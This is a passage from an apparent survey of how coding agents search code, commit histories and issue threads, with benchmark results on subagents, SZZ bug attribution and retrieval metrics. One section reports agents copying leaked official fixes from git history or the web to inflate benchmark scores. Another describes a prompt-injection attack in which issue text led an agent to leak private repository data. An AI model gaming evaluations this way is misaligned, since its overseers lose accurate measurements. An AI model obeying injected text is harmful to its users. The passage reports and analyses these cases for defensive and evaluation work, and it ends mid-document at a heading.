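A fact can be lost in the request to the subagent or in the subagent's report. In one of the web searches, the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026. GPT-5 did not recognize it and had its subagent look up the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so the final answer was wrong even though the search had worked. A model that searches directly can make the same bad guess, but it sees the results and has a chance to correct itself.

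*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured a similar loss when a main agent delegated coding to a subagent. In one case, the main agent had the name of the field that would contain a document, `file_data`, but did not pass it to the subagent. The subagent guessed other names, and the finished program never read the document. Losses of this kind affected 29 of 292 programs (9.9%). This is a lower limit, because the count excludes details that the main agent passed on only after the subagent had written the code.

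In the bookkeeping example, suppose the main agent asks a subagent why the importer rejects the file in issue 412. The subagent finds the commit of 3 March, follows its reference to issue 398 and reads that the developers wanted to lower the limit for previews only. It then reports:

```
A commit of 3 March lowered the column limit from 20 to 12
to save memory, as discussed in issue 398.
```

The subagent's report is accurate but leaves out "for previews only". The main agent therefore concludes that the developers chose the limit deliberately, and it tells the user to split the file instead of fixing the bug. The subagent had read the decisive sentence, but it dropped those words because its summary had to be short and the request did not explain what the main agent would use the answer for.

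The request could have caused a different error. If the main agent had not mentioned that version 2.3 accepted the same file, the subagent would have had no reason to look for a recent change and might have reported only that the importer allows at most twelve columns.

### Making the hand-off safer

One remedy is to return the locations and exact wording of the evidence along with the conclusion:

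```
Cause: the limit in importer/reader.py:74 fell from 20 to 12
Commit of 3 March: "Reduce memory use on large imports, see #398"
Issue 398, comment 5: "Lower the limit to 12 for previews only"
Not checked: release date of version 2.3
```

This report is still short, but it shows the main agent that the commit did more than the developers had agreed on. The last line identifies what the agent still has to verify. The file paths and line ranges that SWE-grep and FastContext return would not be enough here, because they cannot point to a comment in an issue thread or to a commit message.

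Locations help only if the main agent reads them and there are not too many. In one FastContext run, on a bug in the website generator Hugo, the subagent returned a broad list with many irrelevant files. The main agent fixed the bug but searched the repository again itself. It ran 170 commands for reading and searching and used 3.6 million tokens, compared with 83 commands and 2.0 million tokens in the run without a subagent.

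A harness can also check the evidence automatically. When Gu and Lin's subagents answered questions from a collection of documents, the harness searched the source for each quotation and reported to the main model whether it appeared word for word. With this check, the system answered 663 of 694 questions correctly, as many as the main model did alone, while the main model's cost fell by 59%. The check can catch an invented quotation, but it can't detect when a subagent leaves out an important sentence.

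In their instruction for programming tasks, Gu and Lin limit reports to 150 words and ask for file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. They also warn the main model that reports can be wrong and tell it to check a fact before basing a fix on it. They tested the instruction only as a whole, so it is unclear how much these rules contributed.

In the web searches, some sites blocked access and the subagent did not always report this, so the main agent could repeat the request and be blocked again. On items where a page had blocked access, models that searched directly answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% for those that had to delegate. Stojanovska and colleagues found that telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

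The main agent can also avoid unnecessary hand-offs. FastContext's instructions tell it to search directly if the issue already names the file or function. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a more general rule. They represent a run as a graph in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it depends on. If a single link connects two parts of the graph, a subagent can take over one part and pass on one result. They prove that dividing a run at such a link never increases the total context the models process, provided the designer knows the whole run in advance.

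In practice an agent has to guess where those links will be. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work among agents. On command-line tasks, where steps depend closely on one another, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77.1% as a single agent and 69.1% to 73.1% with the three methods. On research tasks, which are easier to divide, two of the three methods scored slightly higher than the single agent.

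Running more subagents in parallel has also brought limited benefits in programming. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification. Parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points, but a run cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Unlike separate searches, building a program requires the agents to fit their parts together. In the bookkeeping example, one subagent could read the issue threads while another examined the code, but the main agent would need the exact wording from both to notice that the commit did not match the decision.

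## How fetched and supplied context compare on commit histories and issue threads

Most of the experiments described so far tested searches of source code. The question about the column limit also depended on a commit message and an issue thread, and few studies have compared fetched with supplied context on such material. In the most direct comparison, by Härtel (May 2026), the same language models classified repository material either from a prepared prompt or as agents with a shell and a copy of the repository.

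### Four classification tasks

The items and their correct labels came from four earlier studies in which people had done the classification by hand.

| Question | Items | Context supplied to the model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Does this changed line contribute to the bug fix? | 212 code lines | The block of changes around the line |
| Does this review comment discuss a possible security defect? | 135 comments | The comment, the full discussion and details of the pull request |
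| Does this commit correct, adapt or improve the program? | 129 commits | The commit message |
| Is this a real software project, as opposed to homework or an experiment? | 172 repositories | The directory listing and the README file |

The agents started with little more than a pointer to the item, but they could look up everything in the right-hand column and the rest of the repository.

Härtel tested eight configurations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered from the supplied context after writing out their reasoning. Sonnet also answered without reasoning in one configuration, and from the item's name alone in another, to check whether it had memorized the labels. The other three configurations were agents, one using Mistral and two using Sonnet with different tool-call formats. Llama could not call tools reliably enough to run as an agent. The eight configurations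 produced 4,943 valid classifications in total.

In the table below, a prompt that did not fit into the context window counts as a wrong answer. The ranges cover the two Sonnet agents.

| Correct labels | Sonnet, supplied | Sonnet, agent | Mistral, supplied | Mistral, agent | Llama, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code lines | 55.2% | 53.8–56.1% | 54.7% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Review comments | 57.0% | 59.3–63.7% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
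| Commits | 91.5% | 89.1–89.9% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Repositories | 83.1% | 84.3–87.8% | 70.9% | 78.5% | 65.1% |

Neither approach is better overall. Each figure is uncertain by about four or five percentage points, so most of the differences could be chance. The Mistral agent showed the clearest gain of any agent, on repositories, where Härtel estimates a 78% probability that its real advantage is more than five points. On code lines, the same agent had a 51% probability of being more than five points worse.

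The repository task is a weak test of context, because Sonnet got 82% right given only the repository's name. It had probably seen many of these projects in training. On review comments and commits, Sonnet did worse from memory than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

For commits, the model without tools saw only the message, while the agents could also read the changes. The agents still scored one or two points lower. A message usually states the purpose of a commit, so reading the code may add little. In one case, a developer wrote that a commit would "fix" a check for an empty list, but the commit only replaced the check with an equivalent one and adjusted some logging. An agent that read the change could see that it corrected nothing, but saying so counted as wrong because it didn't match the human label.

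Härtel did not test a prompt that contained both the message and the changes, so the experiment compares two ways of building a classifier. It can't show whether a text is as useful when an agent fetches it as when someone supplies it. The agents did reach similar accuracy without anyone designing a separate prompt for each task.

### Cost, overflow and doubtful labels

Agents cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much as the same model with supplied context. Sonnet's average cost per classification was 2.6 cents with supplied context and 6.7 or 8.5 cents as an agent. Mistral's rose only from 0.44 to 0.51 cents, partly because it took about six steps per item while Sonnet took ten. The agents were also slower, taking 21 to 29 seconds instead of five or six.

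The cost of a prepared prompt grew with the size of the material, while the agents' cost barely depended on it. Once the material exceeded about 30,000 tokens, the cheaper Sonnet agent cost less than the prepared prompt. The longest prompts failed because they overflowed the model's context window. This happened 25 times with supplied context, mostly on long review discussions, and never with the agents. The windows held only 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, so a current model with a million-token window would probably overflow less often.

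The models' low scores on code lines and review comments are partly a problem with the labels. On 254 of the 648 items, at least two of the main configurations disagreed with the human label. Härtel examined 100 of these disagreements:

| Diagnosis | Cases |
|---|---|
| The instructions allowed more than one answer | 40 |
| The human label should change | 37 |
| The human label was right | 17 |
| The evidence could not settle the question | 6 |

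The labels for security comments were the least reliable, and 20 of the 28 examined needed to change. They came from an earlier study of Härtel's, which had labeled the comments without the surrounding discussion. Härtel concludes that such labels may understate the accuracy of methods that see more context. That is plausible, but the published breakdown does not separate agents from models with supplied context, so it is unclear which of the two would benefit from better labels. Härtel, the paper's only author, was also the only person who judged the labels.

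The agents almost never answered "unclear". People had marked 86 items that way, and the three agents together gave that answer only twice on those items. Some of the items may have become clear with more context, but an agent that has read part of a history still seems to tend toward a definite answer, which is a drawback when the history doesn't contain one.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Llama 3.3 two months earlier. Newer models have more training in tool use and longer context windows, so both approaches would probably do better today.

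### How an agent searches a history

Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, offers several ways to search it. Two of them would find the change to the column limit in the bookkeeping program:

```
git blame -L 74,74 importer/reader.py
git log -S "MAX_COLUMNS = 12" --oneline -- importer/
```

The first command shows the last commit that changed line 74. If a developer had later re-indented the line, it would show the re-indentation commit instead, and the agent would have to rerun it on the version before that commit. The second command lists the commits that changed how many times a string occurs in a file. It would skip the re-indentation commit, but the agent has to know the exact string.

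If the agent knows only that version 2.3 worked and the current version fails, it can use a binary search. It tests the commit halfway between the two versions, keeps the half in which the fault must have appeared, and repeats. This takes about log₂ n tests for n commits, or about ten for 1,000. Git can automate this with `git bisect`, but each test requires building and running an old version of the program. The agent can instead read the code at each halfway commit and judge whether the fault is already there. This is easier to set up, but one wrong judgment discards the half of the history where the fault first appeared.

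### Finding the commit that introduced a bug

Researchers have worked for two decades on how to find the commit that introduced a bug, given the commit that fixed it. The classic method, known as SZZ after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, runs `git blame` on the lines that the fix deleted. It finds nothing if the fix only added lines, and it searches the wrong file if the bug began in a different one. LLM4SZZ, a method from 2025, adds a language model. A fixed pipeline supplies the model with the fix and the commits that `git blame` found, and the model decides which of those commits caused the bug.

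In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) let an agent investigate instead. Their SZZ-Agent starts with the commits that `git blame` found. If it rejects them all, it collects the history of every file the fix changed and runs a binary search, reading the code at each midpoint. When about 30 commits remain, it chooses one directly.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Most bugs come from a single commit and the agents usually name one commit, so the score is close to the share of bugs for which the method finds the right commit.

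| F1 score | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A better model does not explain the improvement, because LLM4SZZ scored only 0.65 on the Linux bugs when it used Claude Opus 4.5, the same model as SZZ-Agent. Memorization of the fixes does not explain it either, since SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on 100 Linux fixes from after the model's training data ended. These results are stronger evidence for fetched context than Härtel's classification tasks, although the agent also had more commits to choose from than the pipeline did.

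Risse and Böhme then varied the parts of the design. On the newer Linux fixes, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.77 when the agent received only the fix's message, to 0.73 when it received only the changed code, and to 0.48 when it received neither. The binary search was unnecessary. Without it, the agent scored 0.82, a difference that means little on 100 bugs, and the cost per bug fell from $0.67 to $0.33.

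This result led to Simple-SZZ-Agent, shown in the last row of the table. A program puts all the candidate commits into a folder as files. There can be more than a thousand, so the agent doesn't read them all but takes a short string from the fix, typically about 20 characters, and searches for candidates that contain it. In one case, the fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, so the agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. On average it ran about three keyword searches and read ten files per bug.

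The score stayed above 0.80 with up to 1,000 candidates and fell to 0.72 with more, while the cost barely changed with their number. Simple-SZZ-Agent combines preparation with search. A fixed rule selects the candidates, and the agent decides which to load into its context. The agent therefore can't find a commit that the rule leaves out. In four of its 13 failures on the newer Linux fixes, the bug had started in a file that the fix did not touch, so the right commit was not among the candidates.

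### Special tools for history

An agent with access to the whole repository can follow a bug into other files. In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini five tools based on Git commands, which trace a line, show a commit, find commits that added or removed a string, follow a function's history, and search the code at a given commit. In the prompt, they advised the model to begin with `git blame`, to look past commits that only reorganize code, and to ask whether the bug would exist without the suspected commit.

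On 1,500 Linux fixes, AgentSZZ scored 0.75 and LLM4SZZ scored 0.59 with the same model. AgentSZZ helped most where `git blame` is weakest. Across all the datasets, its recall was 64%, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ, on fixes that only added lines, and 37%, compared with 14%, on bugs that began in another file.

One of those bugs was in a Linux driver for storage devices. `git blame` led the agent to a commit that had replaced indirect calls with direct ones. The agent recognized this as a reorganization and searched the repository for the function the driver called. A search of the history for one name failed, so it tried the function's older name. This led to a shared library commit that had rewritten how the system handled events four years before the fix. The agent checked three related files and gave the right answer after ten turns.

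To find out which parts of the design mattered, Lyu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| F1 score | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Without the advice in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Without shortening of tool results | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Without any tools | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

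Shortening the results cut token use by a third but slightly lowered accuracy on some datasets. The version in the last row had no access to the history, so its failure shows only that the model had to look things up. Lyu and colleagues go further and take it as proof that specialized tools are indispensable.

Their comparison with mini-SWE-agent, which had only a shell, is more relevant. Mini-SWE-agent scored below 0.3 on every dataset while using almost ten times as many tokens, and it often inspected one related commit after another without settling on a cause. Yet Risse and Böhme's simple agent did well with general tools for reading and searching files, even with cheap models. With MiniMax M2.5, it scored 0.79 on the newer Linux fixes, at four cents per bug. One likely reason is that a program had already gathered the candidates. If so, a narrower search space may matter more than specialized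 commands.

When AgentSZZ failed, its answer was usually close to the correct one. In a sample of 50 errors, it chose a plausible nearby commit 24 times and a later, related one 11 times. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so a user could not have relied on its stated confidence to catch the mistakes.

Both studies started from a finished fix, which reveals the faulty code. A user reporting a bug has no fix, and may not quote an error message that the agent could search for instead. Risse and Böhme leave open whether their method would work from a crash report or a failed test.

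### Past commits and issues as a guide to the code

An agent can also use the commit history before a fix exists, because earlier fixes show where similar problems have occurred. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, added this ability to LocAgent, the agent built around a graph of the code. For each issue, they collected the 7,000 preceding commits and any linked issue threads. The agent could search the commit messages by keyword, then open a commit to read its changes and the linked discussion. It could also read summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files.

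The agent, which used GPT-4o, had to name the files that needed editing. With the history, its first five suggestions included all of those files for 76.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% without it. Past commits alone raised the share to 74.3%, and the summaries alone raised it to 72.8%. On 130 newer issues, the history raised the share from 63.1% to 66.2%, which is only about four more issues.

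Results differed widely between repositories. The agent succeeded on 17 more of the 231 Django issues, but on six fewer of the 46 issues from the group of repositories with the shortest histories. Wang and colleagues suggest that a short history contains mostly irrelevant commits, which distract the agent. They also report a clear link between the length of a history and the benefit, but their figures support this only for the group with the shortest histories. Among the other repositories, pytest had the shortest history and the largest gain, while astropy had more than twice as many commits and no gain.

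In their experiment, searching Django's commit messages by keyword led the agent to the right files for 79.7% of the issues. Semantic search did so for 73.6%, barely above the 72.3% that the agent reached without any history. Commit messages often contain the names of classes and functions, and two names with similar meanings can belong to code that does different things. This result is for one repository and does not cover complaints from users who don't know those names.

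On issues that the agent solved only with the history, consulting it raised the average cost per issue from $0.54 to $0.89. The increase was almost as large on issues that the agent failed with or without the history. Issue threads are harder to reach than commits because the method depends on commit messages that mention an issue number. If a developer leaves the number out, the agent can find the change but not the discussion behind it.

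### Fixes from the future

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench take a bug that developers have already fixed and return the repository's working files to their state before the fix, but Git may still hold the later commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public environments for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, can retain these commits in branches, tags and Git's internal records. An agent can then read the official solution with an ordinary command.

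*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) traces one such run, on a bug in a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The description suggested that a similar bug had occurred before, so the agent looked for the original fix. It queried the commit history once, filtering by an issue number, and found a commit with exactly the change it needed.

In 2025, researchers at Meta reported the problem in SWE-bench, whose maintainers had tried to hide the later history but had not removed all of it. The maintainers then removed the later commits from the benchmark's environments and made further corrections in early 2026. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that a separate set of 300 issues in other programming languages also still contained the fixes. After its researchers removed them, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points,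 Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

Agents find more leaked answers on the public web than in a repository's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model judged that the agent found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. When Cursor closed both routes, the agent's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The older agent scores on SWE-bench quoted earlier are therefore probably not much inflated, although such a leak could not have raised the scores from prompts that Jiang and colleagues filled with current code.

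The repairs differ in how much legitimate history they leave. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removes only the commits after the starting point. Cursor replaces the entire history with a single new commit before each run. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans the commands `git log` and `git show`, and counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used either one. The last two methods prevent cheating, but they also take away the commits that would explain why a line of code exists, so an agent that is good at reading histories gains nothing from that skill.

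*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixes from the revised benchmark's history and blocked all network access except to the model. In an earlier round of the work, a frontier model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

Outside a benchmark, finding an existing fix is often the best thing an agent can do. If a developer had already corrected the column limit on an unreleased branch of the bookkeeping program, the user would want to know. The studies of history search were designed to keep agents from benefiting from such fixes. AgentSZZ restricts its history searches to commits from before the fix, and Wang and colleagues included only earlier commits and removed issues whose text overlapped with the one under test.

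### Outdated and hostile text in issue threads

An issue thread records what people believed at different times, which may not match what the code does now. A comment on issue 412 might recommend a setting that a later version removed, and nobody may have corrected it. An agent that accepts the comment will pass on bad advice, but it can check the comment's date against the commit history and look for the setting in the current code. A model given only the thread can't do this. Including the code in the prompt allows the same check, although Liu found that contradictions within a prompt can mislead a model.

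Anyone with an account can usually write in a public project's issue threads, including people who want to misuse an agent. A thread's text enters the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow instructions in the thread as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to GitHub. When a user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, it followed hostile instructions in one of them and copied information from the user's private repositories into a public pull request.

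Supplying the thread in advance does not remove the hostile text, although a person who selects the material may notice it. The greater difference is that an agent can act on the hostile instructions with whatever permissions it has, while a model without tools can only give a bad answer. An agent that investigates bugs needs to read the repository and its issues, but it rarely needs access to other private repositories or permission to publish anything, so its developer can withhold both.

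## Evidence the agent misses or finds and does not use

In the bookkeeping example, the deciding evidence is a comment in issue 398, where the developers agreed to lower the column limit for previews only. An agent can fail to use that comment in four ways. It may never run a search that would find it, for instance because it looks only at code and opens no issue threads. It may stop too early, as the agent in the example did when it accepted the commit message as the full explanation. It may open issue 398 but misread the comment as approval of the whole change. Or it may understand the comment and still leave it out of the answer, as the subagent did in its short report.

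The user gets the same wrong answer whether the agent misses the evidence or finds it and does not use it, but the remedies differ. A better search tool does not help an agent that has already read the comment. In the failures that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues sorted by cause, the agent with semantic search missed the right code about three times as often as it found the code and misread it. Other researchers measure the problem by comparing the code an agent reads with the code the task requires.

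### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a fix requires 120 lines of code. The agent reads 400 lines, and 90 of them are among the 120. Then

recall = 90 / 120 = 0.75

precision = 90 / 400 = 0.225

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.225 / (0.75 + 0.225) ≈ 0.35

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by reading everything. If it read all 100,000 lines of a repository, its recall would be 1, but its F1 would be only about 0.002.

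F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which may not suit an agent. If an agent reads 310 unnecessary lines and misses 30 necessary ones, the extra lines use tokens and may distract the model, but the missing lines may include the one that explains the bug. Recall also depends on whether it is measured by file or by line. An agent that opens the right file but reads the wrong part of it has a file recall of 1 and a line recall of 0.

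### Code inspected and code used

*ContextBench* (February 2026) is a benchmark that applies these measures to 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. It takes its tasks from existing benchmarks, favoring those that few agents had solved or that required changes in distant parts of a repository.

Experienced developers marked the code that each task requires. They started from the official fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on, which took about 40 minutes per task. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and had it write five patches. If one passed the tests, the marked code was sufficient, and a second developer removed anything redundant. If none passed, two more developers marked the task, and the three agreed on a final version. The marked code averages about 460 lines per task.

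One check of whether different fixes require different code compared two working fixes for each of 82 tasks. The code traced as necessary for the two fixes overlapped by 95% on average. However, the paired fixes behaved identically, so the result is weak evidence about fixes that take another approach.

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and lines it had used to write it. The recall and precision scores compare this list with the marked code, so they do not count everything the agent opened. Four models worked on a subset of 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell:

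| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File F1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Line recall | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Line precision | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Line F1 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Retrieval steps per task | 5.9 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 22.2 |
| Lines per step | 119 | 30 | 26 | 12 |
| Drop from inspected to listed code | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
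| Cost per task | $0.45 | $0.76 | $0.38 | $0.91 |
| Tasks solved | 47.2% | 53.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% |

(The F1 scores are averages over tasks, so they differ from what the average recall and precision would give.)

The models had almost the same F1 scores but searched differently. GPT-5 took few steps and read long excerpts, totaling about 700 lines per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro read only about 200 lines, less than half the average amount of marked code. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 had higher precision than recall for both files and lines, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the models favor recall over precision.

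The drop is the share of inspected necessary code that the agent did not list. If the agent read 100 necessary lines and listed 57 of them, the drop is 0.43. The researchers interpret this as code that agents find and then fail to use. The two models with the largest drops solved the fewest tasks, which fits that interpretation, but a weak model could be bad at both writing patches and keeping track of what it read. The agent also writes the list itself and may leave out code that influenced its patch.

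### Whether elaborate harnesses help

The same researchers ran GPT-5 in five harnesses: mini-SWE-agent; SWE-agent and OpenHands, which have special tools for files; Agentless, which follows a fixed pipeline; and Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository.

| | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
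| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 45.2% |

They conclude that elaborate harnesses add little to retrieval and may be over-engineered. The file scores support this, since mini-SWE-agent has the best F1 by a wide margin. Agentless has the highest line F1, but that figure is probably not comparable with the others. It exactly equals the F1 calculated from average recall and precision, while every other F1 in both tables is lower than that calculation gives, as is normal when F1 scores are averaged over many tasks.

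SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus solved 9, 9 and 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that the extra tools hurt. The three harnesses also had the highest file recall, and their F1 was lower because of poor precision. F1 penalizes them for reading unnecessary files, which may have little effect on the repair.

In one failure the researchers examined, a bug report about Django mentioned the error code E028. Agentless selected ten files that matched other words in the report, but not the file that produces this error, so all its later steps worked on the wrong code. In another, Django ignored a time zone setting with several kinds of database. OpenHands searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses. It saw folders for the SQLite and Oracle databases, and even reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it repaired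 only the MySQL code. In a third, Prometheus read two methods of a class but not the one that creates its objects. Its patch passed that class the wrong kind of data, and 26 tests failed.

### How much evidence a repair needs

*SWE-Explore*, another 2026 benchmark, tests search separately from repair. An agent receives one of 848 issues from 203 repositories and returns a ranked list of relevant code, up to a fixed number of lines. The researchers derived the correct answers for each issue from at least two successful runs by strong models, and treated code that several runs had read as especially relevant.

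According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general coding agents usually found the right file but covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent scored almost the same, and replacing the model did not remove the gap between finding files and finding lines. CoSIL, a research system that follows links between parts of the code, covered many more lines. Ranking files by keyword in a single pass was barely better than chance, because words such as "overflow" can appear more often in templates and documentation than in the faulty code.

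These percentages are much lower than the line recall in *ContextBench*, but the two benchmarks define relevant code differently, and a line limit lowers recall when a task involves a lot of code. An agent repairing a bug can also keep reading after it finds the first useful passage.

*SWE-Explore* gave a repair model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the most relevant passages, with or without irrelevant code. On the easier tasks, repairs mostly failed when the model saw less than half of the passages, and the success rate jumped between 50% and 75%. Irrelevant code did little harm once the model had the important passages. On the harder tasks, more passages helped much less, presumably because the model could not write the fix even with the relevant code.

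This favors recall, whereas Cognition gave more weight to precision when it trained SWE-grep. But the repair model in this experiment, unlike Cognition's main agent, could not search again for missing code. Prompt size also matters. *The Recall Trap* (2026) reports that a retriever set to maximize recall reduced the number of issues resolved when the amount of context was fixed, a condition in which each added passage replaces another.

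Newer models also have trouble locating code. In the benchmark of linked tasks by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex edited the right file in 54.0% of tasks, the right function in 19.3% and the right lines in 14.7%. It still solved 22.6%, so some of its successful fixes must have been in different places from the developers' own. On 400 tasks from two projects, *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) measured a recall of 0.43, a precision of 0.38 and an F1 of 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.37 when it could use a graph of the code, slightly higher than Opus 4.6's without one.

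### The right code and the wrong patch

Finding the code does not guarantee a correct fix. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analyzed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses and recorded how far each failed run had progressed. They counted a step as reached if the agent covered at least half of the files or functions that the official fix changes. For GPT-5 in SWE-agent, the failures divide as follows:

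| Where the run failed | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| It did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| It opened the files but missed the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| It saw the functions but edited other code | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| It edited the right functions, but the patch was wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, better search could have directly prevented only a small share of these failures. On PolyBench Verified, which contains 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, GPT-5 missed the right files or functions in 60% of its failures. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did not open the right files in 99% of its failures there. The share of failures that come from search rather than repair therefore depends heavily on the model and the repositories.

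The last row can also include runs that missed evidence. Kim and colleagues checked only for code that the official fix changes, but a correct fix may also depend on code it leaves unchanged. A run like the one in which Prometheus overlooked how a class creates its objects could therefore count as a bad edit, even though the agent had not read enough.

Some agents wrote an edit that resembled the official fix and later overwrote or damaged it. This happened in 97 of 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In five of these runs, the earlier edit was identical to the official fix, and all five edits passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

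One experiment tested whether agents fail to recognize important code. The harness alerted GPT-5 each time it opened a file that the official fix changes, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.0% to 70.6%. The alert contained no new code, so the agent must have made better use of code it had already found. A real harness doesn't know the fix in advance, so a second version sent the alert when at least three of six other models had opened the same file. The success rate with this version was 69.0%, an increase that could be due to chance, and about half of the alerts pointed to files that the fix does not change.

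### More exploration without more solutions

GPT-5 inspected only one file for 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it solved. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *RepoMirage* whether agents would still succeed if they had to combine information from several files. To test this, they published a version of the benchmark in May 2026 in which the programs behave the same but the code is harder to follow.

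They made three changes. Imports no longer lead directly to the code they load but pass through a chain of four additional files. The file that needs fixing has a new name, and near-copies with small differences sit beside it. Fixed values, such as the column limit in the bookkeeping program, are in separate data files. Eight models then worked on the same issues in mini-SWE-agent. The table shows four of them and the average for all eight:

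| | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Files opened, original | Files opened, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Average of all eight | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

In the altered repositories, the agents opened almost three times as many files and solved about a quarter fewer issues. These figures show that the agents noticed they needed more information but often could not use it. This does not mean that reading caused the failures, since the altered repositories require more of it.

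Li and colleagues also wrote tasks that test this skill directly, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports or identifying which of several similar files the program runs. The average success rate across these tasks and the issues that require changes in several files was 25.3%. In these runs, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were more likely to follow one exploratory step with another and less likely to start editing, a pattern the researchers call exploration drift. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents with a limit of 120 commands tended to use them all on exploration and submit nothing, until the harness began to show how many they had used.

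On the broken import chains, a short description of the altered structure raised GPT-5's success rate from 11% to 82%. But the description explained how the researchers had altered the repository and which role each file played, so it spared GPT-5 much of the work that the task was meant to test.

Their proposed remedy, RepoAnchor, leaves that work to the agent but separates exploration from solving. In the first stage, the agent only examines the repository and writes a summary of the relevant files, the links between them and the places it may need to edit. In the second, it receives the summary with the task and writes the solution. All four models tested improved on every type of task. The agent has to state what it found before it edits anything, and the editing stage starts without the dead ends of the search. Suri and colleagues' CodeScout also worked better as a separate stage than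 as an instruction to the agent during its run. As with a subagent, a fact that the summary omits may not reach the second stage.

### Searches that find nothing useful

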